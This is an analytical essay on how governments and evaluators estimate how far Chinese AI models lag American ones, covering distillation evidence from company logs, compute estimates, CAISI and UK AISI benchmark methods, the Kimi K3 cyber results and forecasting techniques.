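Intelligence agencies have targeted private companies for interception before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on in 2014, showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network. An intercept can reach an agency within hours, but encryption may make it unreadable. A company can also keep its most important discussions on an internal network or in a meeting room. Technical messages are easy to misread too. If two teams use similar code names, an analyst may attribute one model's scores to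 the other.

### AI companies' own logs

Foreign developers use American AI companies' products, so these companies hold evidence that agencies would otherwise find hard to obtain. Each request leaves a record of the account, time, network address, payment method and text of the question.

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), in which the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of such attacks. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about one per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

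Single requests looked harmless. Investigators noticed the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent enormous numbers of near-identical prompts focused on a few abilities, such as coding and using software tools. To identify the developers, they compared network addresses and request metadata (details about a request other than its text), and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. The metadata led them to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, they also compared the campaign's timing with the company's published product plans.

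The MiniMax campaign is the most interesting for timeline judgements because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An analyst with those logs would have had close to a direct view of the unreleased MiniMax model's development, including what MiniMax was trying to improve and how quickly its engineers could change course, weeks or months before the release.

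Logs contain only the questions a developer asked and the answers it received. They do not show whether training on those answers worked, or how good the resulting model was. A company also sees only its own traffic, and can miss campaigns within it. Commercial resellers hide users by spreading requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When a company bans an account to protect its model, it also loses a source of information.

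Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion. It supports export controls, and argues in the same post that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is and strengthens the case for restricting chips. It describes the kinds of evidence behind its attributions but does not include the logs, so readers have to trust its claim of "high confidence". The accusation could still be true, and the counts and methods are specific enough for another AI company or an agency with access to the records to check.

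In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported. The accusation supports Anthropic's account if the agencies had their own evidence. But Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so some of their evidence may have come from Anthropic.

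### From chips to capability

DeepSeek's V3 is a good test of how far an analyst can get from a chip count, because the developer later published enough to check the answer. The calculation is

*C* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *t*

where *C* is the total computation, *N* the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each chip, *u* the utilisation (the share of that speed the developer actually achieves) and *t* the time in seconds.

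DeepSeek reported a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At 35 per cent utilisation, the cluster can perform about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

An outsider without DeepSeek's report would not know the chip count or the utilisation. If the analyst could narrow the count only to between 1,000 and 4,000, and the utilisation to between 25 and 50 per cent, these would be the possible results for 90 days, in units of 10²⁴ operations:

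| Number of chips | 25% utilisation | 35% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 2,048 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| 4,000 | 7.7 | 10.8 | 15.4 |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest, although neither input looks wildly uncertain.

The middle estimate was good. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of text). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To complete that many in 54 days, the chips' utilisation must have been about 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

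That check covers one cluster and one training run. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, including many slower ones made for the Chinese market. If so, the company's total capacity was around ten times that of the V3 cluster. Both figures can be right, since a company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. The larger figure would be more useful to an agency judging what DeepSeek might train next.

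An analyst could not have judged how capable DeepSeek's models were from computation alone, even with an exact figure. The company built R1 by further training V3's base model to reason at length before answering. R1 solved about 80 per cent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition, against 39 per cent for V3. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, around five per cent of what V3 had needed, so an analyst tracking only chip use would have seen little sign of the improvement. Distillation can also make a model much more capable with little additional computation.

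Chip counts are more useful for ruling out advances than for confirming them. If a training run would need ten times the computing power a company could plausibly assemble, the company is unlikely to complete it soon using the same method. Such a judgement is most likely to fail if the company finds a more efficient method.

### Who does the work, and under what orders

In 2021 the CIA created a China Mission Center and a centre for technology and other transnational subjects. Ellis told The Washington Times in 2025 that the agency's Directorate of Science and Technology, its research arm CIA Labs, and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for the intelligence agencies, were all looking at different routes to human-level AI, but he would not name the routes. The other four governments have published less about which of their units follow foreign AI.

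The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) contains the clearest public instruction to collect intelligence on foreign AI. It recommends that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security, with the involvement of the intelligence agencies, CAISI, the Department of Energy and two White House offices. The Commerce Department is to work with intelligence officials to find diverted chips, and to explore features that let a chip's location be verified. The Pentagon and ODNI are to keep updating their comparison of how far American, rival and adversary security services have adopted AI. This provides some of the comparison missing from National Intelligence Estimates, although it covers adoption rather than the ability to build a frontier model.

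These are recommended actions in a policy plan, and a later administration could drop them more easily than a law. The laws that the US Congress has passed deal more explicitly with the agencies' own use of AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) provided for chief AI officers in the intelligence agencies, and required them to share reusable systems and track how well their AI performs. That should help analysts, but it does not require them to study China.

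More specific orders may be secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* puts its detailed budget recommendations in a classified annex, which includes a schedule of spending that has the legal status of public law. Readers of the public text therefore cannot work out how much Congress wants to spend on watching foreign AI.

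Intelligence is of little use without people who can interpret it, and officials have complained for years of a shortage. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, called the lack of talent the government's "most conspicuous AI deficit". The commission was mainly concerned with people to buy and build AI, but agencies need similar people to judge whether a Chinese paper describes a real advance. In 2023 the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that the resources devoted to the threat from China had been "completely inadequate", a broader criticism that would also cover technology. Ellis has acknowledged that the American agencies did not monitor technological and economic targets well enough in the past.

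By September 2026, the CIA was meeting its hiring targets and had its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, Ellis said in a speech reported by MeriTalk. Operations officers recruit and run human sources, so this does not show that the agency has enough analysts who understand how to train a model. Ellis said in the same speech that the agency still needed more technical expertise.

The intelligence agencies have also been short of equipment. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy them advanced AI chips, amid concern that a shortage was delaying their testing and use of new models. The same chips could presumably run Chinese open-weight models on classified networks, where analysts could test them without the developer or anyone else seeing the questions.

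### The CIA's briefings for American AI companies

In December 2026, Hindustan Times' *CIA sharing top secret intelligence with US AI companies* relayed a report that the CIA was giving companies secret information as the race with China intensified. The article cites a long-standing policy against US spy agencies passing foreign trade secrets to private American companies to give them an edge.

Whether the briefings break that policy depends on their content. A warning that Chinese spies are trying to steal a company's model weights would protect the company, while details of how a Chinese laboratory trains its models could help it compete. A briefing on how close that laboratory is to a dangerous capability might do both, because it would be difficult to give engineers enough detail to judge the danger without telling them something commercially useful.

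A directive President Obama issued in 2014 bans US agencies from spying for the commercial benefit of American companies, but still lets them spy on foreign companies for national security reasons. President Trump had not revoked it by late October 2026. David Cohen, who was deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, wants to end the ban. In *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), he argues that it made sense when the United States led in most technologies and the important ones came out of government programmes, but that national security now depends on private innovation. He would limit the targets to adversaries such as China and Russia, and share the results only with designated frontier industries. Rascoe asked him in a December NPR interview, *Former CIA Deputy Director on acting against state-sponsored economic espionage* (2026), whether the Nvidia scandal had made his proposal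 more urgent.

Peter Chase, a former American diplomat now at the German Marshall Fund, thinks the plan invites corruption because officials could give something valuable to some companies and withhold it from others. He says in the Chinese news report *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (观察者网, 2026) that companies might also hesitate to apply for patents in a country whose government is known for taking commercial technology and giving it to competitors. The concern about corruption applies to the reported briefings even if they contain no trade secrets, because a small developer that is left out would know less about its foreign rivals than a large one that is invited.

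Publicity can also make collection harder. After Ellis said in September that information held by Chinese AI companies counted as intelligence, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), focused on how openly he had described companies as CIA targets. China's commerce ministry protested, and in October it published draft rules to protect trade secrets from foreigners. It is unclear whether the remarks prompted the rules, but Chinese companies now have more reason to be careful.

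The agencies may also learn a lot from the companies they brief. An American engineer who has tried a training method can say whether a Chinese claim about it is plausible, and may know from unreleased American models which results are achievable. Companies could also search their logs for accounts that match an agency's leads. The public reporting on the briefings doesn't mention any of this, but the CIA probably asked for information from the frontier model developers it brought in.

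Their answers would need careful handling. AI companies benefit when the government believes China is close behind, since that belief can bring subsidies, contracts and lighter regulation. Circular reporting is also a risk. If the CIA tells a company that a Chinese laboratory is three months from some result, and an executive repeats this to a congressional committee, an analyst elsewhere in the government could mistake the testimony for a second source. To avoid that, the agency would have to record what it told each company, and analysts would have to check that record before counting the company's view as independent.

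## Measuring how many months a foreign model is behind

Governments can check companies' claims about Chinese AI by testing the models themselves, since several leading Chinese developers let anyone download them. But test scores don't directly show how many months behind a model is. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, without giving a lag in months. The model solved 93 per cent of the problems in one mathematics set, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5, but 40 per cent of the tasks on a cyber security benchmark, against 73.5 per cent for GPT-5. The mathematics score suggests that Moonshot had caught up, but the cyber score suggests that it was far behind.

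### One scale for models and tasks

To get a lag out of such mixed results, a tester needs a single number for each model. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) obtained one with an approach based on item response theory, which comes from the design of exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

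*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are exp(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds is exp(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on easy and hard tasks.

CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks, covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks. If every model had attempted the same tasks, the ranking would roughly follow the number each had solved. Estimating difficulty matters because a model from early 2025 and one from 2026 may have few tasks in common. Models that attempted both sets of tasks make the two comparable. CAISI then converts ability into points, with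 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, as in chess ratings.

The lag comes from a chart with release dates along the bottom and points up the side. For each country, CAISI keeps only the models that beat every earlier model from that country and fits a straight line through them. If the American line is *S* = *a* + *bt* and the Chinese line is *S* = *c* + *dt*, where *t* is time, the lag at a score *S* is the horizontal distance between them:

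*L* = (*S* − *c*)/*d* − (*S* − *a*)/*b*

The lag is the same at every score if the lines have the same slope, and grows as scores rise if the American line is steeper. People who looked at the V4 chart disagreed about which it showed. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, described a widening gap, as did The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. A blogger, tomwong001, in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, saw similar slopes and a steady lag of six to nine months. CAISI itself wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

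### DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked through

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI gave it 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260 points, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 28 points either way. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's odds of success on any given task. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and one time in eight on a task that V4 Pro solves one time in a hundred.

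Whole benchmarks show smaller differences because they mix tasks of very different difficulty. On CAISI's hardest cyber set, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of the tasks and V4 Pro about 32 per cent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about five times V4 Pro's.

V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. If the American frontier gained about 460 points in those eight months, it gained about 58 points a month, so V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about half a month of progress. This conversion is rough because American progress comes in jumps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 999, so more than half of the 460 points may have come in the last few months. At the slower pace before February, 28 points would equal closer to a month of progress. Even then, the sampling error is small compared with a lag of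 eight months.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. That is six months less than CAISI's figure, or roughly twelve times the sampling error. CAISI's own scores show how both results are possible:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
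| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
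| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro was clearly behind a two-month-old American model on four of the nine benchmarks, but someone who used only the five science and mathematics benchmarks could truthfully report that it had drawn level.

CAISI's weighting also affects the result. It gives equal weight to five domains, so the three mathematics contests together count for a fifth, as do PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified together. Cyber security, software and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did worst, make up three fifths. If each of the nine benchmarks had counted equally, those domains would have made up four ninths, and V4 Pro would probably have looked better. CAISI's choice is reasonable, because the three school mathematics contests measure much the same thing and the best models already answer nearly every question correctly. However, the confidence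 interval does not account for how a different weighting would change the result.

DeepSeek's choice of tests made V4 look stronger than the company's own description did. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the company's report put V4 at "3 to 6 months behind" the best models. ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger.

### GLM-5.2 and the British cyber tests

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. CAISI did not state a lag, but the models' release dates imply one of about six months overall and four months on cyber tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, a benchmark CAISI keeps secret, compared with the 60 per cent CAISI had recorded for the older Opus 4.6.

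Some of the two months that China appeared to gain on the United States between April and June probably came from changes to CAISI's tests. CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak areas, and added a cyber benchmark. On the eight benchmarks that it gave both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 was about seven percentage points ahead of V4 Pro on the hacking puzzles and within about two points on everything else. Yet its closest American equivalent was four months newer than V4 Pro's.

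UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison would leave out a Chinese model with private weights. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months. The institute had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

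The British figure comes from two kinds of test. In the larger set, models attempt 70 hacking tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with no security training, and the eight hardest normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The other tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

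| Model | Test | Comparable US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, 70 hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months or more |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber only | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
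| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, 70 hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

V4 Pro does not fit the headline estimate of four to seven months. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best American model at hacking even at its release. The longer lags on this range may mean that Chinese models are weaker at carrying out a plan over many hours, or that they lack the skill for one particular step. UK AISI warns that the data cannot distinguish these explanations. It treats cyber ranges as weaker evidence because there are few of them.

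The government figures are broadly in line with outside work. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, using a version of item response theory, and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Its separate figure for open-weight models since January 2026 is four months. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data and put open models four to eight months behind.

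Epoch's numbers also show that converting points into months is unreliable. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the index. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. The two figures probably differ because American models made an unusually large jump in the spring of 2026.

### Kimi K3 and the lead that had supposedly gone

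Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the lead was gone and suggested that the eight-month gap CAISI had measured in spring might have collapsed. Fortune (2026) called K3 a "Mythos-level model" and reported that analysts had not expected China to match Fable 5 until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the common view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

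K3 came first on a leaderboard for website code run by the company Arena, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,618, according to Counterpoint Research. It came third, behind the same two American models, on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine benchmarks. When K3 came out, Sol was a week old and Fable 5 was five weeks old.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, reported very different results. The institutes ran ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to build the most powerful attack it can for each flaw, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, GLM-5.2 24.4 per cent and the best American models 76.2 per cent on average, as reported in The Decoder's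 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the final stage, running any code the attacker likes on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not reach it for any.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven.

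Both accounts can be accurate because they describe different abilities. Arena's scores come from people who compare two answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters would choose K3's web page about 57 per cent of the time. That matters to a web designer, but it is almost no evidence of either model's ability to attack a browser.

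The two sides also compared K3 with different models. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, noted that the rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available. For the joint test, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally block hacking requests, but did not name the models, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Without the names, readers cannot look up the models' release dates, so they cannot convert the joint result into a lag in months.

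CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 gives a rough lower limit on how far K3 is behind. In that report, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 41 and 57 per cent on ExploitBench. K3 scored 32 per cent in July, so it was at least about three months behind. The two sets of runs were not identical, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 in the other, but that difference is too small to change the conclusion.

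The most careful attempt to reconcile the claims is a blog post, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), which applied the same method to two indexes. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's, although the blogger had to calculate its Epoch score from early results. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It also includes difficult mathematics, where K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

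The estimate on Epoch's index is less precise than it looks. The 90 per cent interval around K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to almost four months of progress at 14 points a year. Sampling error, which was negligible in CAISI's analysis of V4 Pro, is therefore a serious problem for a model in its first week.

Moonshot's own results were consistent with the Arena ranking. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 noted, the list had no cyber security, biology or long-document tests, and 24 of the 35 measured vision or work as an agent.

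The Decoder suggests that distillation explains K3's uneven profile. If Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, K3 would have picked up general knowledge and programming but little hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot focused on the abilities its customers pay for. Neither explanation would justify the claim that China had caught up in general. On the evidence of July 2026, K3 was ahead in building web pages and about level in some other coding work, but perhaps five months behind across a broad mix of tests and at least three months behind in exploiting software.

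### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the autumn figures

Moonshot replaced K3 within about three months. K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is K3 with more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just below Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the model before publishing its weights. A low cyber score would therefore have been hard to interpret, since a developer that deliberately removes an ability may well be able to restore it.

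On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges, which had stronger defences than the old ones. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about four months when K3.1 Pro came out and five when Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen. The result also makes distillation a less complete explanation of K3's weakness, because Moonshot apparently found a way to improve its models' hacking ability within months.

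The comparison rests on few runs. On a range called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 per cent, and two with about 6 to 51 per cent, so ten runs each are too few to rule out a considerable difference in either direction. Neither model completed the hardest range, so that test does not show which is better either.

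Other figures from 2026 are harder to compare because they are percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. A percentage gap shrinks automatically as models approach the top of a test. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 was 1 per cent below GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 47 per cent below it on PortBench. An index with more of the easier tests would show China almost level with the United States, and no one could tell from the percentage how long it would take to close the remaining gap.

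In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Because this is a forecast, it does not conflict with a measured lag of four months on cyber tasks.

### Objections to the measurements

CAISI's estimate of how far V4 Pro lags depends partly on PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI wrote and has not released. Critics can reasonably complain that outsiders cannot check a score on a secret test. The usual defence of secret tests is that a model's training data may have included the questions from a public one. V4 Pro was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 34 behind on PortBench, which fits that concern. But the difference does not prove that V4 Pro was trained on the public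 questions, because PortBench may be harder or may test a skill that DeepSeek neglected.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Chinese models were also well behind on tests that CAISI does not control, such as ExploitBench and the ARC Prize Foundation's abstract reasoning set. The secret benchmark makes the exact figure of eight months hard to verify, but there is a substantial gap even without that benchmark.

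Token limits are another possible source of bias. CAISI stops a model on PortBench after one million weighted tokens, counting each token the model writes as one and each token it reads as a fraction of one. A model that needs more steps to reach the same answer may run out of tokens before it finishes. UK AISI checked for this bias by raising its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each Chinese model still matched the same American models.

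That answers the objection about tokens but not the one about money. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal with a fixed budget could afford about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for each one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds. If K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, 22 attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Extra attempts help little on tasks that seem beyond the model, such as the final stage of ExploitBench. So at equal cost, the lag on moderately hard attacks is probably shorter than the published figures, and the lag on the hardest attacks is probably about the same.

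All these lags run from one release date to another, although developers finish models earlier and may never release some of them. If *h* is the time a developer holds a finished model before release, then

true lag = measured lag + *h*(US) − *h*(China)

The gap between two models' release dates matches the gap between their completion dates only if both developers waited equally long to release them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. If a Chinese developer released its equivalent two weeks after finishing it, the true lag would be about a month longer than the gap between release dates. To correct for this, agencies would need secret information about the Chinese delay and cooperation from American companies about theirs. For someone defending a hospital network,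 the better starting point is the day the weights become public, because anyone can then use the model without supervision.

Testers can also underestimate a model, because its performance depends on the instructions and tools it receives. Specialists call the work of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a special prompt from Z.ai, and without it the results were 5 to 10 per cent lower. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a larger effect from late 2024, when the best outside software for steering models through a task raised success on a coding benchmark by almost 40 per cent over a basic setup. Both institutes give every model a similar basic setup, which is fair but may not be how a determined user would run it. UK AISI accepts that its method probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

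Limited elicitation may have lowered K3's score more than most models' scores. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3 before publishing its weights, the institutes could run only some tests, and K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone. Better elicitation would presumably have raised the American models' scores too, so the lag might have changed less than K3's score. But limited elicitation is unlikely to explain why K3 failed to reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws.

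Finally, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips for China, so the US government is assessing a rival's models. The department's preferred answer is unclear, because a long lag suggests that the controls are working, while a short one helps the case for tightening them. Politicians have used both ideas at once. In November, Republican committee chairmen described Chinese models as near the frontier and attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

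CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, which is longer than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months and close to Epoch's long-run average for Chinese models. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, one of several findings that were awkward for American companies. An office that was simply flattering its own side would probably not have published them. A more serious weakness is that the joint test did not name its American models, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, so of the two institutes, only UK AISI now releases new figures to the public. Its lag estimates cover only cyber abilities.

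## Turning a measured gap into a forecast date

A capability lag describes models that already exist, but officials usually want to know when China will reach a given capability. An analyst can estimate that date by extending a trend or by adding the lag to the release date of an American model. Both methods assume that the next year will resemble the last, so a useful forecast also includes the conditions it depends on and the events that would change it. The agencies keep their AI forecasting methods secret, but outsiders can apply these two methods to public figures and check the results.

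### Extending a trend

Analysts can only extend a trend in something that grows steadily. A common choice for AI is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, it will reach a target *H* after

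*t* = *d* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀) months

UK AISI applies a stricter version to hacking, requiring an 80 per cent success rate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, which would put an eight-hour model in January 2029. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which would bring the date forward to the end of August 2027.

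Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 and solved all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison makes the trend's forecast look a little worse than it was, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out. But even if the best model that month could complete tasks four times as long as Sonnet 4.5 could, the faster trend would have given a date of November 2026.

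The trend had looked solid because leaving out any single model moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that check shows only how well the curve fits the models used to draw it, so it could not have revealed that the next two, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, would depart from it. UK AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction, and could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

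### Adding a lag to a known date

The other method adds the estimated lag to the date of a frontier release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so UK AISI's July estimate of four to seven months implies that an open-weight model would match it on cyber tasks between August and November. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, had said that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). In July, however, the institute warned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

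They did repeat it roughly on time. Kimi K3 fell well short, but K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's December tests. Mythos 5 represented the closed-weight frontier in June, so K3.1 Pro is very probably at least as good as Mythos Preview, although the published comparison doesn't test that directly.

The forecast therefore came true near the end of its window. Seven months from 7 April is 7 November, so an analyst who had given that date as the deadline could check the forecast only by finding out which day in November Moonshot published the weights. A deadline of "by the end of November" could be checked without knowing the day.

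To score the forecast, suppose the analyst had given a 10 per cent chance to an arrival before August, 60 per cent to August–November and 30 per cent to a later date. The Brier score extends to several outcomes by adding up the squared errors:

(0.1 − 0)² + (0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.26

In this version of the score, zero is perfect and two is the worst. Someone who gave each of the three periods a one-third probability would have scored 0.67. The analyst did better than that, but one success is weak support for the method. A forecaster who expected an eight-month lag, give or take two months, would also have been right.

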